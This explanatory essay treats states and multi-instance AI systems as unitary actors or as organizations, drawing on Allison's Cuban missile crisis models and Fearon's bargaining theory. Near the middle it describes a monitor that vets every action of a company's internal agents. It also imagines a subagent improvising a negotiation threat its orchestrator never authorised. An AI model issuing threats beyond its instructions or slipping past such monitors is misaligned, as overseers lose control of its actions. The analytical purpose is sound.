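# Unitary actor or organization: how to model AI systems made of many instances in bargaining and crises

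## What does it mean to treat a state or an AI system as one actor?

A unitary actor is a group that an analyst models as if it had one set of preferences and beliefs and made one decision. Journalists use the idea when they write that Moscow refused an offer or that Washington wants a deal. Much of the game theory of war and diplomacy uses it too, modeling two states that each choose as a person would. People who treat states this way know that a state is made up of many people in many offices, but they disagree about when that matters. The same disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, because companies run AI systems as many copies of a model working at once, while writers on conflict between such systems often describe each system as a single player.

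### One decider, and a rational one

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1968) spelled out what it means to treat a nation as a "rational, unitary decisionmaker." The nation has one set of goals, equivalent to a single utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), one set of perceived alternatives, and a single estimate of what will follow from each. An analyst who thinks this way explains an event by finding the goal it would have served. Allison compared the analyst to someone watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer would naturally guess that one player is moving the pieces to win, but some patterns of play would fit better with several organizations each moving its own pieces by routine, or with several players bargaining over every move. Allison based his two rival models on those possibilities.

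Calling a group a "rational unitary actor" means claiming both that it is a single decider and that this decider is rational, with consistent preferences and choices that serve them. Either claim can be false while the other is true. An absolute ruler who starts a war out of wounded pride is a single decider who reasons poorly. Conversely, when a state's leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, each leader may calculate perfectly, yet the decision doesn't reflect a single set of preferences. The political scientist James Fearon left such cases out of his theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), although he thought them very important in practice. He noted in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate but cumbersome name for his subject.

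The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, combined the two claims. His list of forms of irrationality includes confused values, faulty calculation and an inability to receive messages, and it ends with groups whose members have different values and whose organization does not make them act "like a single entity". He also suggested that a neurotic with conflicting goals might for some purposes count as two rational entities that reach collective decisions by a haphazard vote. On that view, the number of actors depends on what the analyst is trying to explain.

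### What the assumption bought

Schelling defended the assumption of rational behaviour as productive, without claiming that governments are cool-headed. He conceded that a theory built on it might be a good approximation or a caricature. The assumption lets the theorist stand in the participant's place and ask what he would do. It also provides a benchmark for judging what people actually do.

Deterrence, the use of threats to keep an adversary from acting, shows why it is useful to treat a state as one actor. A threat works only through what the adversary expects, so a theory of threats needs an adversary with definite expectations. Schelling argued that peace depends on whether either side could destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first, and that equal nuclear arsenals are not enough. If a first strike could do this, a rational government might choose to attack; if not,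 attacking would amount to mutual homicide. Allison observed that Schelling's confidence in this came from calculation rather than a survey of past cases. The method is attractive because it can reach conclusions without such a survey, but for the same reason, a mistake about who is calculating would seriously distort those conclusions.

Fearon used the assumption to set aside some explanations for war. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to reach the same final settlement without fighting. Biased leaders, or leaders who escape the costs, could easily explain why wars happen anyway. Fearon assumed there were no such leaders and asked what could still prevent a deal. He found two convincing answers. Each side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the terms. He accepted that issues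 that cannot be divided might also prevent a deal, but found this explanation less compelling.

### A bargaining example

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A will therefore accept any settlement that gives it at least 50, and B will concede up to 70, which leaves it 30. Any division that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than war. The settlements from 50 to 70 are the bargaining range.

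The figures illustrate a general result in Fearon's article. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability p, and the costs of war to the two states are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. If both states are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff, then both prefer any division that gives A between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> over a war. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, here 20 points out of 100, and does not depend on A's strength. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves to between 80 and 100, which is still 20 points wide.

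Fearon had to assume that the prize is divisible, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that both sides know there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. He doubted that indivisibility is much of a problem, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Powell (2006) later argued that a bargaining range exists even when the issue itself cannot be split.

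Differing estimates are more dangerous. Suppose B puts its chance of winning at 0.7 instead of 0.4. It now expects 60 from a war and will concede no more than 40, while A still wants 50. With these costs, B's optimism leaves no deal that both sides would accept once B puts its chance above 0.6. Two rational deciders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so on Fearon's account the gap must come from information that only one of them has. They could close the gap by sharing that information, but each side can get a better deal by seeming stronger than it is.

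The example can assign each figure to a whole side because it treats each side as a single decider. Suppose instead that A's ruler decides on war and A's subjects bear the cost of 10. The ruler then refuses any settlement below 60, the value of the gamble without the cost. If B's ruler is in the same position, B concedes at most 60, and the range shrinks to a single point. A small private gain from fighting, such as a longer hold on office, is then enough to leave no settlement that both rulers would accept. The model fails here, even though both rulers calculate correctly, because the rulers who choose war don't bear its cost.

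### Commitment and escalation

The range establishes that a deal is possible, but not which deal the two sides will reach. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that at any point in the range, at least one side would have been willing to concede more, and the other side knows it. His solution is for one side to make a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller, who can see the bet, has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

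State A can do the same by signing a contract to forfeit 20 to an outsider if it ever settles for less than 69. Settling for 60 would then leave A with 40, less than the 50 it expects from war, so B can believe that A would refuse. B gets 31 by agreeing to A's demand and expects 30 from war, so it agrees. A commitment here is a promise or threat that the other side has reason to believe. Merely declaring that it would never accept less than 69 would not commit A, because B would know that A still preferred 60 to war.

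The contract has to be visible to B and hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that B might seek out the holder of the bet and pay to have A released from it. B also has to learn of the contract before making a commitment of its own. If B has already bound itself to concede no more than 51, the two commitments are incompatible and they fight, even though both would have preferred any settlement within a twenty-point range.

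Promises, like threats, must be credible. Suppose both states know that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year, and both care only about the lasting division. A offers a permanent settlement in which it keeps 60. Next year, however, A will be able to expect 80 from a war, so it will have reason to reopen the agreement, and B will end up with 20 at most. B can expect 30 by fighting today. Unless A can commit to keeping the agreement, B attacks, even though both would have preferred the permanent settlement. Fearon attributed preventive war to this inability to commit and argued that A's growing power would not be enough to cause it.

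Escalation is a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone at the centre chose it. In the example without the contract, suppose talks stall and A occupies a village on the border. Both sides mobilize, and a full war would now cost each of them 25 instead of 10. The value of fighting falls to 35 for A and 15 for B, and the bargaining range widens to between 35 and 85. For two unitary actors with good information, escalation can therefore make a settlement more attractive, and a government may escalate for that reason. The danger is that if talks still fail, a war would destroy 50 in total instead of 20.

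Talks can fail because the two sides judge a threat differently. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes a player who believes its threat is credible while the other player takes it for a bluff. With the original costs, B might think A's contract is a forgery and offer 60, when A is in fact bound by the contract and prefers to fight.

The last part of the definition of escalation covers more than the model can represent. A border patrol that opens fire under standing orders widens a conflict just as a cabinet decision does. If every move in the game is by definition a choice made by A, the analyst can record the shot only as A's decision.

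### How an AI system is put together

The picture of two single players is easy to apply to AI systems, as Torges does in his article. He likens a standoff between such systems to the Cold War and argues that even a "superintelligent Kennedy and superintelligent Khrushchev" might have failed to avert disaster, because bargaining skill does not determine which of several acceptable deals the two parties should pick. He compares each AI system to one person, but the systems that companies actually build have more than one part.

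A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and its own context. The context is the text the instance works from: its instructions, the exchange so far, and whatever its tools have returned. Two instances with identical weights can therefore have different information and work on different tasks. Creating more instances is cheap compared with training, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of them.

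A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a division of work. In many scaffolds, one instance acts as an orchestrator, which splits a job into pieces and hands them out. A subagent is an instance that another instance has started or given a task. The scaffold may also provide shared memory, a store that several instances can read from and write to, so one can use what another has found without having seen the same text.

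Claude's research feature, whose design Anthropic described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), has most of these parts. When a user asks a question, a lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the scaffold cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts subagents, typically three to five in parallel and more than ten for complex research. Each subagent searches with its own context and sends back its findings. The lead agent combines them, decides whether to start more subagents, and then passes the result to another agent that adds citations.

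Some details of that design make it harder to treat the system as one actor. In the version that Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, so the lead agent and its subagents had different weights. The lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. When early versions gave vague instructions, subagents misread the task or repeated each other's searches. However, the subagents had no tasks except those the lead agent gave them, and the user received a single answer. Anthropic reported that the system beat a lone Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent on an internal test, but that figure measures research performance, which does not require a single will.

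In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in September 2026 that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the count at about 30,000. According to Mint, it refers to Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent can carry it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents need not form one team with a common task, so the count is best read as a measure of how much parallel work a single company can run. Still, one firm's AI workforce is already the size of a large organization, and a central monitor can veto its individual actions, though it rarely does.

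Such a system could take the place of state A, with an orchestrating instance conducting the talks. One subagent estimates the chance of winning at 0.6, and another, working from different documents, estimates it at 0.8. A third, told to press the other side, writes to B that A will accept nothing below 69. If the orchestrator planned the message, B faces something close to Schelling's negotiator. If the subagent improvised it, the orchestrator may have no record of the threat in its context and may settle at 55 an hour later. If all the instances run on the same weights, B might reason that any of them would have written the same thing in the same position, and treat the message as evidence about the whole system. The company that built the scaffold and can shut it down may have had no part in the exchange.

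Hammond and his co-authors warn that groups of agents could develop goals that nobody can ascribe to any individual member. Philosophers and economists have worked out formal tests for when a group counts as an agent in its own right. But when a system of this kind threatens, promises or attacks, B needs to decide who has acted before anyone could apply those tests, because what B should believe about A's next move depends on the answer.

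## How did organizational models change the account of the Cuban missile crisis?

In October 1962 the United States government had to work out what the Soviet Union was doing in Cuba and who in Moscow had decided on it. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. President John F. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later and spent the rest of the week in secret discussions with a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExCom). On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which could keep out further weapons but not remove the missiles already there. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them.

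Early accounts of the crisis mostly described a contest between two players. In a 1968 paper, Allison argued that they left out the government machinery that had produced the events. The paper, a version of which he published as an article in 1969, explained only the blockade. In 1971 he expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, which also covered the placing and withdrawal of the missiles. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, the political scientists Bendor and Hammond (1992) counted 84 citations of the article and the book in 58 journals in 1990.

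### Three kinds of explanation

Each of Allison's models has a unit of analysis, the thing the analyst sets out to explain. In the rational actor model, the unit is an action a nation chose, and the analyst explains it by the goal it served. The model predicts that a nation becomes less likely to choose an option as the option's disadvantages grow. It also predicts that two states will be more willing to fight limited wars if each could strike back after a nuclear attack, because neither expects the other to answer a limited war with a nuclear one.

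The unit of analysis in the organizational process model is an organization's output, such as an intelligence report, a war plan or a naval patrol. Large organizations coordinate their members through standard operating procedures, which are routines fixed in advance for particular kinds of situation. Allison compared these to American football plays, in which the quarterback calls the play but the players carry out movements they have already rehearsed. Leaders likewise choose among the programs their organizations have ready. On Allison's account, the Russian tsar could order only full mobilization or none in 1914 because his army had no procedure for partial mobilization. An analyst using this model explains an action by finding the routine behind it, and predicts what a government will do tomorrow by starting from what its organizations are doing today.

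The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 shows how the organizational model differs from the rational actor model. The American commander there, Admiral Kimmel, had received a formal war warning, reports that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes, and word that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. A rational commander with that information would have had the fleet at sea and aircraft patrolling around the island. The Navy did neither, and its activity on 7 December was the same as on 6 December and almost the same as on 5 December.

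The bureaucratic politics model treats a government's action as the outcome of bargaining among officials. They share power, and each sees the issue from a different post, with a career, a department and a view of the national interest to protect. The analyst explains an action by finding out who took part, what each person wanted and how much influence they had. The model predicts that officials' positions will tend to follow their jobs, or as Allison put it, "where you stand depends on where you sit." It also predicts that governments will sometimes do things that none of their members would have chosen, because the final action combines several compromises and mistakes.

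| Model | What the analyst explains | What counts as an explanation | Typical prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | A nation's choice | The goal that the choice served best | Raising the cost of an option makes it less likely |
| Organizational process | An organization's output | The routine that produced it | Behaviour tomorrow will differ little from behaviour today |
| Bureaucratic politics | The outcome of bargaining among officials | The players, their aims and their power | Policy changes when influence shifts from one group to another |

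### Why did the Soviet Union place missiles in Cuba?

Two analysts at the RAND Corporation, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, had used the rational actor model to explain why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. They listed the goals Moscow might have had and compared each with the details of what it did. The idea that Khrushchev was only probing American intentions failed this test. A probe would not have needed the intermediate-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to see than the medium-range missiles also being installed. In his book, Allison considered five possible goals and found improving the nuclear balance the most convincing. The United States was well ahead in long-range missiles, and shorter-range missiles in Cuba could reach American cities.

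Bendor and Hammond objected that rational choice theory does not limit an actor to one goal. The Soviet Union might have cared most about the nuclear balance and still have wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. They noted that later conferences between American and Soviet participants tended to confirm the importance of the balance. Even so, showing that missiles were not the best way to defend Cuba does not rule out its defense as one motive for the decision.

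Whatever the goal, the plan depended on secrecy until the missiles were ready, but the way Soviet units carried it out gave the missiles away. The units built anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba in a trapezoidal pattern that a CIA officer, Colonel Wright, recognized from photographs of sites that protected strategic missiles inside the Soviet Union. His observation helped lead analysts to the area where the U-2 found the launchers, which the crews had made little effort to hide from aircraft. It is hard to see why a single planner who wanted secrecy would have allowed either mistake.

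According to the organizational process model, the Soviet crews built the missile sites in Cuba the way they had learned to build them at home. Bendor and Hammond considered this one of the model's interesting suggestions, but they pointed out that there may also have been sound engineering reasons for the standard layout. The missing camouflage is better evidence for the model because engineering doesn't explain it, although haste might.

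An analyst using the bureaucratic politics model asks which Soviet officials wanted the missiles and what problem each hoped to solve with them. One might have worried about the nuclear balance, while another worried about Cuba or the cost of building more long-range missiles. Allison believed that Soviet leaders were always struggling for power, so that their decisions about weapons were also moves in that struggle. By his own standard, however, testing such an account requires access to many of the participants before their memories fade, and Western scholars in the 1960s had no such access to the Soviet leadership.

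### Why did the United States choose a blockade?

Allison began with the explanation he thought most analysts would give. The ExCom considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. Diplomacy would give the Soviet crews time to finish the missile sites. An invasion would set American troops against Soviet ones, and an air strike would kill Russians and might lead to a Soviet move against Berlin. A blockade was firmer than a protest and less violent than an attack. It left the next move to Khrushchev, any clash at sea would take place where the American navy was strongest, and the United States could still go further if the blockade failed.

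These are good reasons for a blockade, but they do not explain when Kennedy learned of the missiles or why he believed he had the options he did. Allison traced both to organizations. On 12 September an American agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile, but his report took nine days to reach CIA headquarters. On 19 September, before it arrived, the most senior American intelligence board concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Shipping analysts had correctly recorded that two Soviet freighters with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, which meant that their cargo was bulky but light. But the analysts knew that the Soviet Union was short of ships, so its use of those two did not alarm them.

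The flight that finally found the missiles was also delayed. On 4 October a committee of officials decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, which the planes had avoided for a month for fear of anti-aircraft missiles. The CIA and the Air Force then argued over whose pilots should fly it, while the State Department pressed for less risky methods. The successful flight took place ten days after the decision. A quarrel over pilots at such a moment would make no sense for a government with a single will, but it makes sense as part of a long dispute between the two organizations over who controlled U-2 intelligence.

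Allison's most striking evidence concerns the air strike. Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first favoured a "surgical" strike that would hit only the missiles. The Air Force worked out the details, and its plan called for at least 500 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against missile sites, storage depots, airfields and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. Its planners had classed the missiles as mobile and assumed that only extensive bombing could guarantee their destruction. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy that a surgical strike could be no more than 90 per cent effective. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts checked how mobile the missiles were and found that moving them and setting them up again would take six days. They then added a surgical strike to the workable options.

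The rational actor model can explain this episode as Kennedy choosing sensibly on bad information. It does not explain why the information was wrong, or why the error made a small attack look useless and a large one necessary. The organizational process model explains both, since the Air Force already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro and measured success by how certain destruction was. A better estimate might not have changed Kennedy's decision, however. A strike that destroyed nine missiles in ten could still leave some able to fire, and his brother Robert, the Attorney General, had compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor.

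The Navy had its own plan for the blockade. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, went to its operations room to ask what it would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Admiral George Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and said the answer was in there. According to the usual account, Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and the Navy complied. Allison doubted that the Navy had complied. It boarded its first ship 180 miles northeast of Nassau, and from this he calculated that the destroyer must still have been on the original line, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba. He conceded that his reconstruction was partly speculative.

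The bureaucratic politics model focuses on the argument inside the ExCom. Kennedy's first reaction on hearing of the missiles was "He can't do that to me!" He ruled out doing nothing because he had publicly promised to act if offensive weapons appeared in Cuba, congressional elections were three weeks away, and Khrushchev had privately assured him that no such weapons were going there. McNamara at first saw little change in the military balance and asked what difference it made where a missile came from. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw a chance to get rid of Castro.

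McNamara soon realized that Kennedy wanted strong action and began to argue for the blockade. Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, joined him. The air strike had many supporters, but these three were the advisers Kennedy trusted most. Allison therefore thought an air strike would have been most likely if the missiles had appeared in April 1961, when Robert Kennedy and Sorensen were not yet part of the inner circle on national security and the military chiefs had more influence. The strategic problem would have been much the same, so the rational actor model gives no reason to expect a different choice.

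### Why did the missiles come out?

Allison's 1968 paper ended with predictions about when a state surrenders. He meant them for North Vietnam, but they can also be applied to Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles, which the paper did not discuss.

According to the rational actor model, a state gives up when it expects to lose more than it would gain by continuing. That fits the end of the crisis fairly well. The United States had far stronger forces around Cuba and was preparing to use them. Khrushchev also gained from withdrawing the Soviet missiles, because Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. In Fearon's terms, the two leaders found a settlement inside the bargaining range.

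Under the organizational process model, a state is likely to retreat clumsily. Leaders learn of their losses from organizations that tend to understate them, and no organization has a plan ready for giving up, so the first offers are likely to clash with what the state's own forces are doing. The last days of the crisis fit this pattern. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next day a second message added the removal of the Jupiters to the terms, and Soviet air defences in Cuba shot down a U-2. The change in terms is only weak evidence for the model, though, because a single bargainer may also demand more when he thinks the other side will agree.

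One prediction of the bureaucratic politics model fits the crisis poorly. Allison expected that strong advocates of a war would rarely abandon it, and that surrender would usually come after their rivals had gained power. But Khrushchev had promoted the missile plan himself, and he gave it up within a week of Kennedy's speech and stayed in power for two more years. This may be partly because Allison was writing about wars, in which leaders have had years to tie their careers to victory.

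Another of his suggestions fits much better. He thought that the American and Soviet leaders, each responsible for a possible nuclear war, would understand each other's problems better than their own colleagues did. If so, a private channel between them would offer the best hope of ending a crisis. When he wrote this in 1968, the private assurance about the Jupiters was still secret.

### What did later evidence change?

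The secret assurance overturned one of the main points in Allison's reconstruction. His rational account gave several reasons why Kennedy could not trade the Jupiters, including that a concession in the middle of a crisis would invite further demands and persuade European allies that Washington would sacrifice their security for its own. The reasons are plausible, but Kennedy later abandoned his refusal in private. Allison also repeated the claim that Kennedy had ordered the Jupiters out before the crisis. The declassified directive of August 1962 only asked the Defense Department what could be done to get them out of Turkey.

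Later Soviet disclosures made an invasion look much more dangerous than it had at the time. Allison put the number of Soviet troops in Cuba at 20,000, but there were about 42,000, and they had battlefield nuclear weapons. The rational account had held that American superiority around Cuba was great enough for the United States to escalate safely, step by step. Kennedy's advisers made that calculation without knowing about the battlefield weapons.

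Historians also revised the account of 24 October, when Soviet ships appeared to stop just short of the blockade. Allison had repeated Secretary of State Dean Rusk's remark that the two sides were "eyeball to eyeball" and the Soviets had blinked. Naval records later showed that the ships carrying weapons had turned back the day before, hundreds of miles from the line. This correction supports the organizational process model because it shows how slowly information about the ships reached the people deciding how to respond.

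### How much did the president control?

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) made one of the first major criticisms of the book, on political as much as historical grounds. It argued that Allison's approach hides the president's power and gives leaders an excuse for their failures. If bureaucracies make policy, voters have no reason to punish the people in charge of them. The president chooses the heads of the main departments, decides whose advice he will hear, influences their budgets and can dismiss them. In Krasner's view, bureaucracies make policy on their own only where the president isn't paying attention.

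Krasner found support in Allison's own material. The advisers' jobs would have been a poor guide to their views. McNamara ran the Defense Department but argued for restraint while his generals wanted to attack. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen spoke for the president and had no department to defend. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who led the case for an air strike, held no office. President Kennedy also overruled the ExCom when it decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site after the loss of the U-2 on 27 October.

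Allison had partly anticipated this. He wrote that officials bring convictions, debts and personal loyalties to a job that affect what they do in it. This answer preserves the model but makes an official's position much harder to predict, because it can follow from either the job or the person.

The air strike is a better counterexample to Krasner, who accepted that organizations sometimes fail to present an option but blamed this on a lack of presidential interest. Kennedy raised the surgical option repeatedly and questioned the Air Force commander in person the day before his speech, yet he still received an estimate that reflected the Air Force's assumptions. A president can order an organization to answer a question without being able to check the answer. Civilian experts did eventually correct the estimate, but only after Kennedy had announced the blockade.

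Bendor and Hammond made a related criticism of the bureaucratic politics model. The model treats policy as a compromise that nobody intended, but by the end of the week the blockade was the option that Kennedy and his closest advisers preferred. Bendor and Hammond suggested that much of the ExCom's argument may have been among people who wanted the same thing but disagreed about what would work. People who share a goal try to persuade one another and have less need to bargain. Allison could answer that the discussion did change what the government did, since Kennedy started the week wanting an air strike. But one would also expect persuasion to change minds in a team whose members have no conflicting interests.

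### Can simple routines produce sensible behaviour?

Bendor and Hammond thought that Allison had also defined the models too loosely. They proposed sorting models of policy by four questions: whether there is one decider or many, whether the deciders have the same goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. This gives twelve types of model. Allison's rational actor model is of the simplest type, with a single rational decider who has complete information. His other two models, which he presented as distinct, can both involve many imperfectly rational deciders with conflicting goals, which makes it hard to tell which assumption is responsible for a given result.

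Their classification is useful for AI systems because it includes the case of many decision-makers who share a goal but have different information. Anthropic's research system came close to this case, and its early versions duplicated searches, which shows that coordination can fail even when interests don't conflict.

The two critics also rejected the idea that an organization following simple routines must behave in simple or rigid ways. One of their examples is tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A player following this short rule cooperates indefinitely with a friendly opponent but stops cooperating with a hostile one after a single round. Another example is a rule that turns each number x into 3.7 × x × (1 − x). Starting from 0.4, it produces 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, which would probably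 look random to someone who didn't know the rule. Chess, which Allison used to illustrate his models, has a handful of rules and more possible games than anyone could ever play.

Organizations can also do better than the people in them. The American navy had several teams working independently on a key component of its Polaris missile, so that the failure of one would not delay the whole project. If each of n teams has a probability p of succeeding, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With four teams that each have an even chance, at least one would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. But if all four would make the same mistake, adding teams gains nothing, which is a worry when the teams are copies of one AI model.

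According to Bendor and Hammond, Allison took a gloomy view of routines because he compared organizations with a perfectly rational decision-maker, and by that standard they look slow and blind. But Herbert Simon, the organization theorist from whom Allison took many of his ideas, started from individuals with limited time and attention, who benefit greatly from routines. Without routines, the United States could not have photographed the missile sites or run a blockade at a few days' notice.

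In his defence, Allison had said that his propositions were only tendencies, and that routines perform better on average than treating every case afresh. He expected trouble in unusual cases. His evidence about the Air Force also does not depend on a general law that simple rules produce simple behaviour. However, he can no longer assume that behaviour following a routine will be easy to predict, or that clever behaviour must come from a single mind.

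### Did the rational actor model get a fair test?

Allison's version of the rational actor model omitted much of what makes rational choice difficult. Bendor and Hammond pointed out that it left out uncertainty and treated each government as if it were choosing alone, when the result depended on what the other government did. They illustrated this with a small game in which the United States inspects Cuba either closely or casually, while the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles. For the United States, a close inspection is worth 1 if there are missiles and −1 if there are none, while a casual inspection is worth −1 if there are missiles and 2 if there are none. The Soviet Union does better by installing missiles if the inspection is casual, and by not installing them if it is close.

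No fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side would always want to change, so in the only equilibrium both choose at random. If r is the probability that the Soviet Union installs missiles, close inspection gives the United States an average payoff of r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. Casual inspection gives it −r + 2(1 − r), or 2 − 3r. The two are equal when r is 0.6, which leaves the United States no reason to prefer either kind of inspection. A rational Soviet Union would therefore install missiles 60 per cent of the time. No particular goal would explain a choice to install them, because the same goals would lead it to stay out the other 40 per cent of the time.

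Bendor and Hammond acknowledged that many of the tools for analysing one side's uncertainty about the other's aims did not exist when Allison was writing. Even so, his comparison cannot show that rational explanations are inferior, because he compared two new models with a weak version of the rational one. A better version would still not have explained Colonel Wright's trapezoids or the quarrel over U-2 pilots.

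In 1999 Allison published a second edition of his book, written with the historian Philip Zelikow. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition neither explained the crisis nor solved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. This is a serious criticism of a book subtitled "Explaining the Cuban Missile Crisis". It is less serious for the 1968 paper, which made a more modest claim. Allison called that paper a halfway house and left open whether the three models could ever be combined into one explanation.

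### Comparing the models by their predictions

Part of Allison's case against the rational actor model survives these criticisms. An analyst using the model infers a goal from an action, and a resourceful analyst can find a goal to explain almost any action. If the Soviet crews had hidden the launchers well, the analyst could have concluded that Moscow wanted to surprise the Americans. Since they did not, the analyst could argue that Moscow wanted the Americans to see the missiles and take them seriously. Allison himself gave persuasive reasons for Kennedy's refusal to trade the Jupiter missiles, but it later emerged that Kennedy had made the trade.

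The other models can be abused in the same way. Someone who looks hard enough will usually find a routine that resembles what an organization did, or an official who gained from it. A fairer test is to use each model to make a prediction before the result is known. Allison tried this during the Vietnam War. The rational actor model implied that more American bombing would make North Vietnam more likely to surrender. He doubted this, because no state in the five earlier cases he had examined surrendered when the costs first exceeded the benefits. He expected North Vietnam to surrender only after a change in its leaders or in the balance of power among them. It never surrendered, and its army captured Saigon in 1975. That outcome is evidence against relying on bombing, but it cannot show whether Allison was right about what would have led to a surrender.

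Predictions of this kind could help B interpret the message in the earlier example, where a subagent of A writes that A will accept nothing below 69. If A is acting as one rational player, the demand should stay the same whichever instance B talks to next, but change when B changes what A would lose by refusing. If the message came from a routine, any subagent with the same instructions should repeat it, even in a dispute where 69 makes no sense. If it came from a disagreement among instances with different tasks, the demand may disappear as soon as another instance takes over the talks. B could learn a good deal by asking again through a different channel before deciding how to answer the threat.

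## When can a group be modelled as a single actor?

A model that treats a state as a single actor can predict well even though the single actor is a fiction. People rely on similar fictions about each other. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that predicting someone's behaviour from their beliefs and preferences is much easier than predicting it from the workings of their nervous system. Schelling suggested that a neurotic person's mind can be treated as several agents. If so, a critic who refuses to model a state as a single actor because it has parts would have to refuse to model a person that way too.

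Despite their criticism of Allison's models, Bendor and Hammond accepted that treating many people as one unit is sometimes useful. Scholars have limited time, and the assumption lets them spend it on how states respond to one another. If two governments contain six offices each, and every office has two options, there are 4,096 combinations of choices to consider, compared with four if each government is modelled as a single actor with two options.

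This defence works best when the differences inside a state don't affect what it does. A dominant leader can bring that about. If one person settles every question, the state's choices are as consistent as that person's preferences. The leader can also appoint people who share his values, as Krasner thought presidents do.

Strong outside pressure can have the same effect without a dominant leader. When an enemy army is approaching the capital, the finance and defence ministers may agree only that the state should survive, but that is enough to settle what to do. Bendor and Hammond cite the political scientist Robert Art, who found that American leaders were unanimous about using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic once they realized that nothing less would achieve their aims. Leaders who agree to use force can still disagree about how, as the dispute about the air strike on Cuba showed.

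### Three offices and no stable majority

Without a dominant leader or a common emergency, a group may have no consistent preferences. Suppose three offices, with one vote each, must choose between diplomacy, a blockade and an air strike. The State Department wants diplomacy and fears an air strike most. The Navy favours a blockade and considers diplomacy useless. The Air Force wants an air strike, but would choose diplomacy over a blockade, which would give the enemy time to prepare.

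| Office | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Diplomacy | Blockade | Air strike |
| Navy | Blockade | Air strike | Diplomacy |
| Air Force | Air strike | Diplomacy | Blockade |

Diplomacy beats a blockade by two votes to one, since the State Department and the Air Force both prefer it. A blockade beats an air strike with the votes of the State Department and the Navy. But an air strike beats diplomacy with the votes of the Navy and the Air Force, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example of the same form.

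Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the chairman first holds a vote between diplomacy and the blockade, and then one between the winner and the air strike, the group chooses the air strike. If he starts with the blockade and the air strike, it chooses diplomacy. The option he leaves out of the first vote always wins. The group can therefore look warlike under one agenda and peaceful under another, even though each office's preferences stay the same.

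An opponent who treated the group as a single actor would also misjudge how to influence it. Suppose the chairman uses the agenda that leads to an air strike, and the opponent then breaks off all talks, which rules out diplomacy. The group now has to choose between an air strike and a blockade, and it picks the blockade. A rational individual who preferred an air strike to both alternatives would still choose it after diplomacy was ruled out.

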